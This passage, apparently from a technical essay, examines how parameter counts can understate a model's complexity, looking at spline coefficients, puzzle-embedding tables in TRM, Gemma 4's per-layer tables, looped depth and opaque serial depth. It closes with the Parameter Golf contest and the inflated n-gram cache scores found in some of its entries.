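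These functions are usually splines, curves made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. A spline of degree k on a grid of G intervals has G + k coefficients, so the number of nodes says little about the size of a KAN. Take a network with two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which has 15 connections:

| Network with 2 inputs, 5 hidden nodes and 1 output | Numbers per connection | Total |
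|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 weight | 21, including 6 biases |
| KAN, degree 3, 5 intervals | 8 coefficients | 120 |
| KAN, degree 3, 100 intervals | 103 coefficients | 1,545 |

A diagram of the nodes and connections looks the same in all three rows. Some versions of KANs also store one or two extra scaling weights per connection. An ordinary parameter count still reflects a KAN's complexity, because all its coefficients are stored numbers, but it can miss the complexity of a superexpressive activation function. A KAN looks misleadingly simple only to people who count nodes, connections or layers instead.

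Whether 1,545 coefficients are too many for a reader depends on the shapes of the curves. If each curve is nearly a straight line or a parabola, 15 plots may be easier to follow than 21 weights. Kolmogorov's theorem doesn't guarantee such simple curves, because the one-variable functions it provides can be extremely irregular. The designer can check whether fine detail in the curves matters by refitting the KAN with a coarser grid. If five intervals do as well as 100, the designer can keep the smaller version. If accuracy drops sharply, it depended partly on that detail.

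### Stating precision and charging for functions

A budget should limit the bits in each stored number as well as how many numbers there are. To enforce this, an auditor can round every stored number to the allowed precision, run the model with arithmetic of that precision and measure accuracy again. Boué's parameter fails this test because rounding it to 64 bits destroys every value after the sixth. Litzenberger's 36-parameter adder, which needs 64-bit numbers, would fail a 32-bit limit. Multiplying the number of parameters by the bits in each gives a total that designers can't reduce by packing several values into one number. This total should also include constant inputs and fixed repeat counts.

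Limiting precision doesn't help if the designer can put the answers into the activation function. A designer who defines σ as the finished model needs no parameters. The budget should therefore list the functions that don't count toward it, such as addition, multiplication, comparison and ReLU, and count every other function by the length of the code and stored data needed to compute it. A function made for one dataset will usually add a lot to the total.

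Penalizing complex functions isn't enough either without a limit on precision. Sine takes very few bits to describe, and a short program can generate even the library of polynomials in order. The complexity is in the long numbers that select a particular result. Description length includes both the functions and these numbers, because it counts the bits in the program and in its parameters.

Sine and cosine need separate treatment because many ordinary models use them, for instance to encode positions in a sequence or the time of year. In Yarotsky's analysis, sine on a bounded interval behaves like the standard activation functions, with a complexity that depends on the interval's length. This suggests that sine need not count against a complexity budget if its input covers only a few cycles over the whole range of the data. A yearly pattern in ten years of sales figures goes through ten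 cycles, which anyone can check on a plot. The sine classifier, by contrast, can need up to 2⁴⁹ cycles between zero and the point 1/2 to label 50 points.

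## Checking lookup tables and stored memories

A lookup table returns a saved answer for each key, so it can be right without doing the calculation behind the answer. People who have memorised the sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 carry a small one in their heads. It has 100 keys, and since no answer exceeds 18, five bits are enough for each. The price of any table is

size in bits = keys × width × bits per number

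where the width is how many numbers the table stores for each key. The memorised sums cost 100 × 1 × 5 = 500 bits. A table with the sum of every pair of 10-digit numbers would cost about 10²⁰ × 1 × 35 bits, or over 400 million terabytes. Nobody needs one, because people split long numbers into columns and reuse the 100 sums with a rule for carrying. A table's size therefore depends on how its designer organised the keys as well as on how much there is to store.

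The formula omits the rule that turns an input into a key, and that rule needs its own row in a component ledger. Designers often leave the table out of a model's stated size because each calculation reads only a few of the table's entries.

### Puzzle tables in small recursive models

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI, unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) is a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few example pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid.

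*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a network that repeatedly improves its own answer. With 7 million parameters, it solved 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2, better than several large language models of the time, with "less than 0.01% of the parameters". ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI competition, gave the work its top paper award for 2025 and also describes the model as having about 7 million parameters.

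The 7 million parameters are the network's weights. TRM also has a table of puzzle embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it learns during training. Training uses up to about 1,000 versions of each puzzle, with the grid rotated or reflected and the colours swapped. Each version has its own identifier (ID) and its own row of 512 numbers in the table. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports 875,617 rows for ARC-AGI-1. These rows hold 448 million numbers, or 98.5% of the model's parameters. At 32 bits per number, the network takes 27 megabytes and the table takes 1.8 gigabytes.

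Related models have similar tables. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) came before TRM, and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) came after it. VARC treats the puzzles as images and has no such table, and CHARM is Zhao and colleagues' own system. The last column gives the share of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved within two attempts:

| Model | Network alone | Network and table | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
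| HRM | 27M | 475M | 40.3% |
| TRM | 7M | 455M | 44.6% |
| URM | 14M | 462M | 61.8% |
| VARC | 73M | 73M | 60.5% |
| CHARM | 14M | 44M | 84.0% |

In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) independently counted the parameters of HRM, TRM and URM, and their totals agree to within about 0.3%.

TRM is only 4% smaller than HRM by the all-in count, although its network is a quarter the size. VARC has the largest network of the five but the second-smallest total. TRM is still tiny next to DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, at 0.07% of its size, up from 0.001% when only TRM's network is counted. CHARM's lead in accuracy comes largely from extra training examples that programs generated from the puzzles' rules, so the table above doesn't show that a smaller memory works better.

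Jolicoeur-Martineau does disclose the embeddings in an appendix on training settings. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) describes TRM as having 7 million parameters "plus task embeddings". The embedding table matters only for ARC-AGI. On very hard Sudokus, all puzzles share a single embedding, so the 5 million parameters behind TRM's 87% accuracy are essentially the whole model. The finding that two layers generalise better than four also comes from those Sudokus.

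### What happens without the right key

TRM inherited its table from HRM. According to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM's network receives only a grid and an ID, never the example pairs that a human solver would study. Training uses those pairs to adjust the table row for each ID. It includes the pairs from the evaluation puzzles and withholds only the answers to their final questions. When the model is later given one of those questions, the row is its only source of information about which rule to apply.

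Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested how far TRM depends on this key. They ran a publicly released copy on the 400 evaluation puzzles and changed nothing but the ID:

| ID supplied | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Correct | 40% |
| The same blank ID for every puzzle | 0% |
| A random wrong ID | 0% |

They conclude that this copy of TRM cannot work without the correct ID. They also suggest that each row may act as a stored program that the network carries out, and that much of the system's capacity is therefore in the table. They call this a hypothesis because they looked only at the model's answers, not its internal workings. They don't claim that other versions of TRM behave the same way, or that similar models couldn't learn to rely less on IDs.

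Roye-Azar and colleagues also say, correctly, that the result doesn't imply leaked answers, but the reason they give seems to be wrong. They write that the evaluation IDs do not overlap with the training IDs. But according to both ARC Prize and Neri and colleagues, the evaluation puzzles' examples train the same rows that the model later looks up. There is no leak because the answers being tested stay out of training.

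The drop to zero shows that the row is necessary, but not how much information it stores. A person who saw only the new grid, without any examples, would also fail. Even a row that stored only a few bits could be indispensable if it was the only clue to the rule.

ARC Prize trained HRM only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, which are part of the full training set of 960. HRM solved 31% of the 400, compared with 41% after full training. Most of its score therefore comes from learning the particular puzzles on the test, and less from skills it picked up elsewhere. This means a new puzzle requires more training. ARC Prize's run on 100 hidden puzzles took over nine hours, including training.

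### How much of the table the model needs

One way to measure what a table contributes is to shrink it. Zhao and colleagues made the rows narrower, retrained TRM on ARC-AGI-1's training puzzles and counted how many it solved within two attempts:

| Numbers per row | Solved |
|---|---|
| 512 | 49.8% |
| 128 | 47.7% |
| 32 | 45.5% |
| 8 | 38.3% |

Accuracy tended to fall as the table shrank, but the smaller differences are uncertain because repeated runs of the full table varied by about 2.5 points. The trend suggests that the model uses most of its table, although a table one sixty-fourth the size kept about three quarters of the accuracy.

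Zhao and colleagues shrank the table in a different way and got a different answer. The original table has a separate, unrelated entry for each version of a puzzle, much like a table of all 10-digit sums. Zhao and colleagues split the key into its parts. They store one row for each puzzle, one for each of the eight rotations and reflections, and a set of colour pieces that the model can rearrange to represent any of the 362,880 colour swaps. A small learned formula combines the parts. Each version of a puzzle also keeps a narrow row of 32 numbers for anything the shared parts miss.

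They tested these memories on the evaluation puzzles with a 14-million-parameter network, with and without the program-generated examples:

| Memory | Size | Solved, with generated examples | Solved, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 449M | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Shared parts only | 1.5M | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Shared parts and narrow rows | 30M | 80.7% | 62.7% |

The structured memory in the last row has about one fifteenth as many parameters as the full table and scores 2.2 and 2.7 points higher, leads somewhat larger than the typical variation between runs. With the generated examples, even the shared parts alone matched the full table in a single run. That system has 15 million parameters in total, so a recursive model for these puzzles can be small. Without the generated examples, the shared parts alone lost more than eight points, so how much the model needs to store depends on what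 else it can learn from.

A raw parameter count is therefore only an upper limit on what a table contributes, and the size of the training data supports this. Neri and colleagues report that the training set contains 3,988 example pairs before rotation or recolouring. A grid has at most 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, so the pairs contain at most about 24 million bits, or 3 megabytes, in total. At 32 bits per number, the table has room for about 600 times as much, and the extra space can hold only repetition and arbitrary effects of training.

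Splitting a key across several tables can also hide where facts are stored. In another test, Zhao and colleagues used separate tables for puzzles, rotations and colour swaps, and added up the three rows. This worked as well as the full table when the colour table could have up to 362,880 rows. When they allowed only 1,000 colour swaps, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 45.5%, while the full table did no worse under the same restriction. The larger colour table probably did better because each of its rows served only a few examples, so it could store facts about particular puzzles. An auditor should therefore check how many examples share each row and not rely on the table's name.

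### Language models with an "effective" size

The stated size of Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, also leaves out large tables, which give each layer extra numbers for every token. Google DeepMind counts 2.3 billion of its 5.1 billion parameters as "effective". The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail for a ledger:

| Item | Parameters | In the effective count? |
|---|---|---|
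| Main token table | 400M | Yes |
| Per-layer token tables | 2,340M | No |
| Other language-model weights | 1,870M | Yes |
| Image encoder | 150M | No |
| Audio encoder | 305M | No |

*Gemma 4* (2026), a technical blog post, gives the size of the per-layer tables, a design first used in Gemma 3n, as 262,144 tokens × 256 numbers × 35 layers. That is 2.35 billion numbers, consistent with the official figure. The effective parameter count includes the main token table, which is also a lookup table, so it doesn't separate calculation from lookup tables.

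Which parameter count is used affects other claims about the model. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says E2B roughly matches the older Gemma 3 27B "with 10x less parameters". The tenfold difference holds for the effective count, but E2B is only about six times smaller when the per-layer tables are included. The report also gives E2B's memory use for text as 4.6 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, which is exactly what 2.3 billion parameters need. The figure therefore appears to leave out the tables, which would roughly double it. Loading the weights takes more memory than the effective count suggests, according to Google's guide to planning memory.

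A later model shows that such a table isn't always needed. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) adapted a Gemma 4 model to turn text, images and sound into vectors for search. They removed the per-layer tables and had each layer compute its extra numbers from the main token table, which reduced the resources the model needed and improved the results. The new model can process text using 271 million parameters, whereas separate tables of the same width for its 24 layers would have needed about 3.2 billion. But a search model has a different job from a chat model, and this one had much further training, so the finding doesn't show that E2B could do without its tables.

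### Conditional memory

Engram, a 2026 design for language models, uses short phrases as keys to a lookup table. A fixed formula called a hash turns the last two tokens, and separately the last three, into row numbers, and Engram passes the contents of those rows to the network. Researchers call this conditional memory because the context determines which few rows the model reads.

Zhao and colleagues added Engram tables of different sizes to a language model with about 286 million parameters. They measured how many bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, where fewer is better:

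| Parameters in the table | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.854 |
| 16 million | 0.851 |
| 254 million | 0.846 |
| 2.02 billion | 0.842 |

The largest table has seven times as many parameters as the network and improves the result by only 1.3%. A table less than a hundredth of that size gives a quarter of that gain. Counting both the network and the table gives the largest system 2.3 billion parameters, which overstates what it can do about as badly as the network's 286 million understates what it stores. As with the puzzles, structure could replace size. A module of 3.5 million parameters that combines the tokens' ordinary embeddings had no effect by itself, but adding it to a table made the table do at least as well as one with twice as many rows.

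### The case for leaving tables out

Someone paying for hardware can often reasonably leave tables out of the count. For each token, Gemma 4 E2B reads 8,960 of the 2.35 billion numbers in its per-layer tables, and fetching them takes no multiplications. The rest can stay in slower, cheaper storage.

Tables are also easy to extend or correct, because changing one row doesn't change the others. Zhao and colleagues took a system they had trained on ARC-AGI-1, froze its shared weights and taught it 233 unseen puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, one after another. With 512 new numbers per puzzle, it solved 40% of them and kept all its earlier knowledge. The original kind of table, which needed about 1,000 times as many new numbers, reached 20%. Edits are less isolated in Engram, where the hash can send unrelated phrases to the same row, so an edit meant for one phrase may affect others.

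How much these arguments help a reader depends on what the rows contain. A tax table can have thousands of entries and still be easy to use, because each entry has a plain meaning and a taxpayer needs only one. A puzzle embedding is also a single row, but it consists of 512 unlabelled numbers that nobody could write or correct by hand. If the budget is supposed to show how much a model has fitted to its data, the puzzle tables should count toward it however readable they are, because their values were learned for this task.

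### Three tests for a table

Roye-Azar and colleagues checked only whether the answers were right. An auditor can learn more by giving one puzzle the ID of another and checking whether the output follows the other puzzle's rule. If it does, the row for that ID stores the rule. In a language model, the auditor could swap the per-layer rows for "Paris" and "Rome", leave the main token table alone and see which answers change. An average row would also be worth trying, since a wrong row can steer the output in a way that a neutral one would not.

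The smallest table that preserves accuracy is a better estimate of the table's contribution than its full size, but the auditor should try more than one way of shrinking it. Narrowing the rows made it seem that TRM needed most of its table, while splitting the key showed that a similar model could drop nearly all of its table.

**Try keys that the model has never seen.** Zhao and colleagues built a test from cellular automata, grids in which every cell changes at each step according to its neighbours. They used 1,500 rules and asked for the grid after one, two, four or eight steps. Each model trained on only one of these step counts for each rule, which left 4,500 combinations of rule and step count unseen:

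| Memory | Familiar combinations solved | New combinations solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 53.9% | 0% |
| Shared parts only | 57.9% | 3.7% |
| Shared parts and narrow rows | 58.9% | 2.7% |

A full table has no trained row for a new combination, so its score of zero is expected. The score also shows that the network had not learned another way to work out the answer. Storing rules and step counts separately helped only a little, and most of what these models learned stayed tied to the combinations they had trained on. Rows for single combinations raised accuracy on familiar combinations and lowered it on new ones.

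## Checking layer limits and repeated computation

TRM's lookup table holds nearly all its parameters, and its network is also small in depth, with only two layers. Calculations within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. People therefore cap the number of layers to limit the longest chain of steps that a model can carry out and that a reader may have to follow.

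A cap on the number of layers limits what a model can compute if each layer runs only once. One example is graph connectivity, such as deciding from a list of roads whether any route connects two towns. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that transformers can solve this problem if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Under standard conjectures about computation, no fixed depth is enough for inputs of every length. But a model can gain depth without adding layers by running the same layers repeatedly.

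### Steps that the layer count leaves out

The simplest way to add steps is to loop, passing the data through the same layers several times. In a September 2026 article, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes two small language models that do this. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice for each token, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times.

TRM loops far more. It keeps a draft answer and a scratch state, both lists of numbers. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's standard version, the two-layer network updates the scratch state six times and then the draft once. TRM does this three times per round, so each round runs 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers in a row. It can run up to 16 rounds.

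A deep equilibrium model has no set number of repeats. Its output is the state z that a layer f leaves unchanged, so that z = f(z, x) for input x. A solver has to find z, which it can do by applying f repeatedly. For example, if f(z, x) = az + x, with x = 1 and a = 0.5, the answer is 2. Repeats starting from zero give 1, 1.5, then 1.75, and ten of them come within 0.1% of the answer. If a is 0.9, the answer is 10 and the same accuracy takes 66 repeats, though both models have one layer. (Algebra gives z directly here, but a layer in a real network usually has no such shortcut.) A budget for this kind of model should state the solver's tolerance and its maximum number of iterations.

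Language models also add steps when they write text, because they run all their layers again for each new token, with everything written so far as input. Even the two-layer adder from the AdderBoard contest runs 22 layers in sequence to write an 11-digit sum, two for each digit.

Voting adds much computation but very little depth. TRM answers up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle and uses the most common answer. The copies can run in parallel, tallying the votes in pairs takes about ten steps, and finding the winner takes up to ten more.

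| System | Layers stored | Layers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, one token | 22 | 44 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B, 1,000 tokens | 22 | 44,000 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, one token | 48 | 192 |
| HRM, 16 rounds | 8 | 384 |
| TRM, 16 rounds | 2 | 672 |
| TRM, vote over 1,000 copies | 2 | 672, plus about 20 small steps |
| One-layer equilibrium model | 1 | One per solver iteration |

The parameter count can leave out weights used in voting, too. Zhao and colleagues note that models in TRM's family also pool answers from several recent checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. Most of their own comparisons use ten checkpoints, so each of those scores requires ten sets of weights, while the parameter count covers only one.

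### What the extra steps did in TRM

Roye-Azar and colleagues tested a copy of TRM trained with four recursion steps, reading out its answer after each step on the 400 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Accuracy was 38.25% after one step and between 40.1% and 40.5% after two, three or four. Steps two to four together raised the number of puzzles solved by about nine. Continuing to six steps made no difference.

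The model solved 29.25% of the puzzles with a single unaltered copy of each, and 40%, or 43 more puzzles, with a vote over 1,000 copies. Roye-Azar and colleagues conclude that, when answering, this copy of the model works more like a single-pass system than a deep one.

That conclusion seems right for the steps they varied, but they measured every step with voting switched on, and a vote may correct the same mistakes that later steps would. The paper also doesn't specify how many of the outer rounds ran at each setting. If all 16 did, on TRM's usual schedule, then one recursion step meant 192 layers in a row, compared with 480 for four steps. The experiment would then show that 192 layers, far more than two, were nearly enough.

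Repetition can also matter more in training than afterwards. ARC Prize found that HRM's outer refinement rounds contributed much of its performance, especially during training. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports accuracy of 19% with one round and 39% with several. The recursion inside each round raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39%.

### Tasks that gain from looping

TRM's results on Sudoku are different. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate versions with different amounts of recursion per round. Accuracy on very hard Sudokus rose from 63.2% in the shallowest to 87.4% with 42 layers in a row, then fell to 84.2% with 72. A network of 27 million parameters that directly predicted the answer solved none of them.

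Other models show the same benefit. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that looping raised the share of valid Sudoku grids from 95.8% to as much as 99.8%, and helped more when the puzzle gave fewer clues. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped transformers learned to combine facts in chains that ordinary transformers have difficulty with, and extra loops at answer time let them handle longer chains.

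These tasks have long chains of dependent steps. Placing one digit in a Sudoku rules out others, which allows the next to be placed, and the chain is usually longer when there are fewer clues. For graph connectivity, the looped model in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) can detect connections up to 3^L links long after L loops, because each loop joins stretches that earlier loops found. Five loops cover 243 links and six cover 729.

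Looping helps little on tasks that depend on stored facts. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites earlier work in which looped models did about as well as ordinary models of equal depth on reasoning but much worse on memorisation. This makes sense because looped models have fewer weights to store facts in. The ARC result may have a related explanation. Training has already stored information about each puzzle's rule in TRM's lookup table, so the network may need only a few steps to apply it.

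More loops do not always improve accuracy, even on suitable tasks. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested binary addition on numbers longer than those in training. Ordinary transformers failed consistently. Some looped models stayed accurate on much longer numbers, but others with the same design failed on numbers only slightly longer than those in training. In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning* (2026), running a recursive model at 16 times its trained depth raised its score on one puzzle set from 62.5% to 63.6% and lowered its score on another.

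The stopping point also has to suit the task. The Sudoku solver in *Form Follows Function* (2026) stops changing its answer once it has found the solution, so extra loops do no harm. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that this behaviour would be wrong for a cellular automaton, because each loop has to move the grid to its next state.

An auditor can measure how much depth a model uses by running it with fewer repeats and plotting accuracy against the number of layers in a row. The test should include runs without voting and report easy and hard cases separately. If accuracy levels off early, the designer can cut the remaining repeats and state the lower number. A flat curve on easy cases alone is weak evidence for cutting them, since harder cases may need the extra repeats.

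### Opaque serial depth

The number of consecutive layers still depends on what a designer calls a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that avoids this problem. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest run of computation with no readable intermediate result.

To calculate it, they break the model into basic operations that take one or two numbers each. A multiplication counts as one step. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a machine can add them in pairs. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

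- The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Strictly, the depth is the smallest total that any circuit of reasonable size could achieve for the same function. Without the size limit, a huge table of all possible answers would make every model look shallow. Nobody can search all the circuits, so published values are upper limits on the depth.

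For Gemma 3, an earlier family of Google's open models, the limits run from 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, only a 2.6-fold increase for 27 times as many parameters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that takes seconds to calculate the limit, though its results are about 28% higher than those they worked out by hand.

If people can read each token, the count of opaque depth restarts at every token, so a 1,000-token answer has no more opaque depth than its deepest single token. The depths add up if the model instead passes hidden states from step to step, which makes 1,000 steps about 1,000 times as deep as one.

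TRM's longest opaque path covers all 672 layers, even though anyone can decode its draft answer after each 42-layer round. The path runs through the scratch state, which also passes from round to round. Nobody can read that state directly, so decoding the draft answer doesn't reset the layer count.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, make the definition of "readable" more specific. Roughly, a result counts if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other material that people understand, and if later changes to the design haven't turned it into a code for something else. For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of d and a context of S tokens, their version of the depth is about

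L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A model with 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 48 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 3,936. Running all the layers four times raises this to 15,744, while the layer count stays at 48. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000. They allow different basic operations from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so values from the two papers aren't directly comparable.

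The calculated depth can depend more on what counts as readable than on anything else. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens at once and revises them in up to 48 steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 23,571 if people can read the intermediate drafts, only 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model. If they can't, it is roughly 48 times as deep in the worst case, or about a third of that in typical use, when the model stops after 12 to 16 steps. Sheffield and colleagues put it in the deep group because it passes hidden values along with the drafts.

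A low opaque serial depth doesn't guarantee that the text explains the answer. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately count text as readable even if training has made it garbled, so that developers can work out the depth before training starts. They also acknowledge that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a misleadingly high value from long chains of operations that each take very little compute. The measure doesn't count work done in parallel, so a vote over 1,000 copies barely changes it.

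The number of loops per token can also understate the length of a model's opaque computation. Transformers save intermediate results from earlier tokens for later tokens to use. In some looped designs, an early loop on one token can read what a late loop saved for the previous token. The opaque path then runs from token to token and grows with the length of the text, even if each token gets only a few loops. An auditor should check which saved results each loop can read.

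The news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used looping, which OpenAI has not confirmed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then wrote that the company's frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4 in this kind of depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the depth of a secret design as a multiple of a publicly known one, but GPT-4's design is not public, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's statement into a number.

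### One rule and a long trace

Repetition makes the model as a whole easier to understand, because there is only one rule to learn. In column addition, for example, a child who can add two digits and a carry can add numbers of any length. Likewise, someone who understood TRM's two layers would know the rule behind all 672, although understanding those two is still a large task because they have millions of weights.

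Reusing the same weights in every loop is less helpful to someone who has to explain a single answer, because the numbers passing through those weights change and the reader has to follow each loop separately. With the decision tree of depth ten, the clerk explaining one case had far less to read than the regulator approving the whole policy. With a looped model, the clerk has more to read, because the regulator studies one short rule while the clerk has to trace the numbers through every loop.

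How hard the trace is to follow depends on what each step produces. In column addition, every step leaves a digit and a carry that anyone can check without redoing the earlier columns. A Sudoku solver's decoded drafts can be partly checked too, since a reader can see which cells changed and whether each new digit fits the rules. A reader can't check TRM's scratch state this way. It therefore seems reasonable to let a model meant to be simulatable repeat a small step many times if each result is readable, but to set a much lower limit on repeats that pass hidden numbers to one another.

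## Counting bytes of code and weights together

Each route in the preceding sections needs its own test. A more direct remedy is to limit the total size, in bytes, of all the files a system needs, whether they hold weights, tables or program code. OpenAI set a limit of this kind in Parameter Golf, a public contest to build the best small language model, which ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026.

OpenAI's terms required the weights and training code to total at most 16 MB (16,000,000 bytes). They limited training to ten minutes on eight H100 chips and evaluation to a further ten minutes. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people, most of whom mentioned using AI coding agents. Many capable people and their software were therefore optimising against the size limit.

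### The score

Entries competed on bits per byte of unseen text, the measure that Zhao and colleagues used for the Engram tables:

bits per byte = −(log₂ p₁ + log₂ p₂ + …) / number of bytes in the text

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A four-byte token with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits to encode, or 0.75 bits per byte. Lower scores are better. *Parameter Golf* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) points out that dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes scores comparable across tokenisers. A vocabulary of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.4 bytes per token, and one of 8,192 covers about 3.7.

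The score is also a compressed size, because arithmetic coding can store the text in about that many bits, and anyone with the same model can decode it. This works only if the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to no more than one, and if the model sets them before it is given the actual next token. The contest's main disputes were about these two conditions.

### What the limit covers

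| Item | Treatment under the byte limit |
|---|---|
| Frozen network | Counts in full. An image encoder with 88 million weights takes 66 million bytes at six bits per weight |
| Large table | Counts in full. TRM's puzzle table is more than 100 times too big |
| Very precise number | Counts by its length. Boué's 400-bit parameter takes 50 bytes |
| Purpose-built code | Counts by the character |
| Software library | Free |
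| Tokeniser | The vocabulary file is outside the total, but the numbers the model stores for each token are inside |
| Running time | Takes no bytes, up to ten minutes |
| Anything learned during evaluation | Takes no bytes |

The first four rows don't require a definition of a parameter, which AdderBoard's entrants had argued over. In the fifth row, imported Python libraries are left out of the count only "within reason", according to CodeSOTA, a site that tracks machine-learning benchmarks. The organisers must therefore decide when a library contains part of the answer.

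### Results

OpenAI's baseline, a nine-layer transformer, scored 1.2244 bits per byte. By the deadline the best verified score was 1.058, 13.6% lower. The score fell by about 0.10 in the first five days, 0.06 in the next thirty and less than 0.01 in the last eight.

Some of the early gain came from using bytes more efficiently. The baseline stored each weight in eight bits. Cutting this to six freed about 4 million bytes, which entrants used to add two layers and make the layers wider. Going down to one bit per weight lost more accuracy than the extra space recovered. A byte limit makes designers trade the number of weights against their precision, whereas a cap on parameters would have penalised the extra weights and ignored the saving in precision.

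Other gains took no bytes. The baseline's scoring cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens, so the first tokens in each block had almost no context. A sliding window that moves 64 tokens at a time gives each scored token at least 960 earlier tokens to work from. This improved the score by 0.032, about a fifth of the contest's total gain, without changing any weights, but it takes 16 times as many runs of the model. Some entrants also ran a few layers more than once, which adds depth without adding weights.

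Time is also harder to limit fairly than size. In *Return to the Competition*, a participant's account, Maio describes renting machines with the same chips and software in different countries. One took 91 milliseconds per training step and another took 216, so the first processed 2.4 times as much text in ten minutes.

For each of 84 techniques, Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared the average score of submissions with and without it. Many techniques looked valuable by this measure. GPTQ, which rounds weights in a way that disturbs each layer's output as little as possible, appeared to improve the score by 0.155 bits per byte. But people tended to adopt it late, when the rest of their model was already good. Among the 429 submissions that scored below 1.10, those with GPTQ did slightly worse on average than those without it, and the differences for most other techniques fell to around zero.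 The comparison is observational, and nearly every strong entry used the most popular techniques, so it can't show that those techniques had no effect. It does suggest that a technique's gain on a weak model poorly predicts its gain on a strong one.

None of this made the entries readable. One entry within the limit had 25 million parameters. Better file compression frees bytes without reducing how much a person has to read, and shortening the names in a program saves bytes but makes the program harder to follow. For a model as small as the five-parameter adder, nearly all the bytes would be code.

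### Tables built during evaluation

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram cache is a lookup table, filled during evaluation, that records which token followed each short n-gram. When the same n-gram comes up again, the program blends the table's prediction with the network's. The table starts empty, so only its code counts towards the limit.

Some gain is plausible, because web pages repeat cookie notices, menus and legal text, but the gains reported in late March were too large to be plausible. RoyiRa (2026), in *Record*, reported 0.1003 bits per byte, compared with 1.1271 for the network without the caches and other evaluation-time methods. The entry met every size and time limit. On 27 March OpenAI's *Pull requests*, the contest's list of submissions, included a claimed record of 0.00000035 bits per byte, which would fit a gigabyte of text in 44 bytes.

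The error arose in three steps:

1. As in Engram, a hash assigned phrases to a limited number of rows, called buckets, so the counts for unrelated phrases ran together.
2. To score a token, the program read the count for the preceding context and the count for that context followed by the correct token. It took the second divided by the first as the probability.
3. As buckets filled with unrelated phrases, the two counts became similar, so the ratio could be high whichever token came next. The program never worked out the ratio for the other tokens, so nothing showed that the total was above one.

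Suppose the context's bucket holds 10 and the buckets for four possible next tokens hold 8 each. Each token gets a probability of 0.8, so the probabilities add up to 3.2 instead of 1. The program reports a loss of 0.3 bits, but the correct loss is 2 bits because the table gives all four tokens the same count.

Idan3011 (2026), in *Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU*, tried to correct this. The new version looked up the counts for all 1,024 tokens in the vocabulary, and its score rose from 0.2722 to 0.3922. Idan3011 took the rise to be the part of the gain that had come from inflated probabilities. The program calculated the table's probability for the correct token as

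p = (c + β · q) / (N + β)

where c is the token's count, q is the network's probability for it, and β is 2. For the probabilities to add up to one, N has to be the sum of the counts for all 1,024 tokens. AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, found that the code still used the context's count. With the correct N, the score was 1.5134, worse than the 1.1474 of the network alone. Idan3011 confirmed the mistake and closed the entry the same day.

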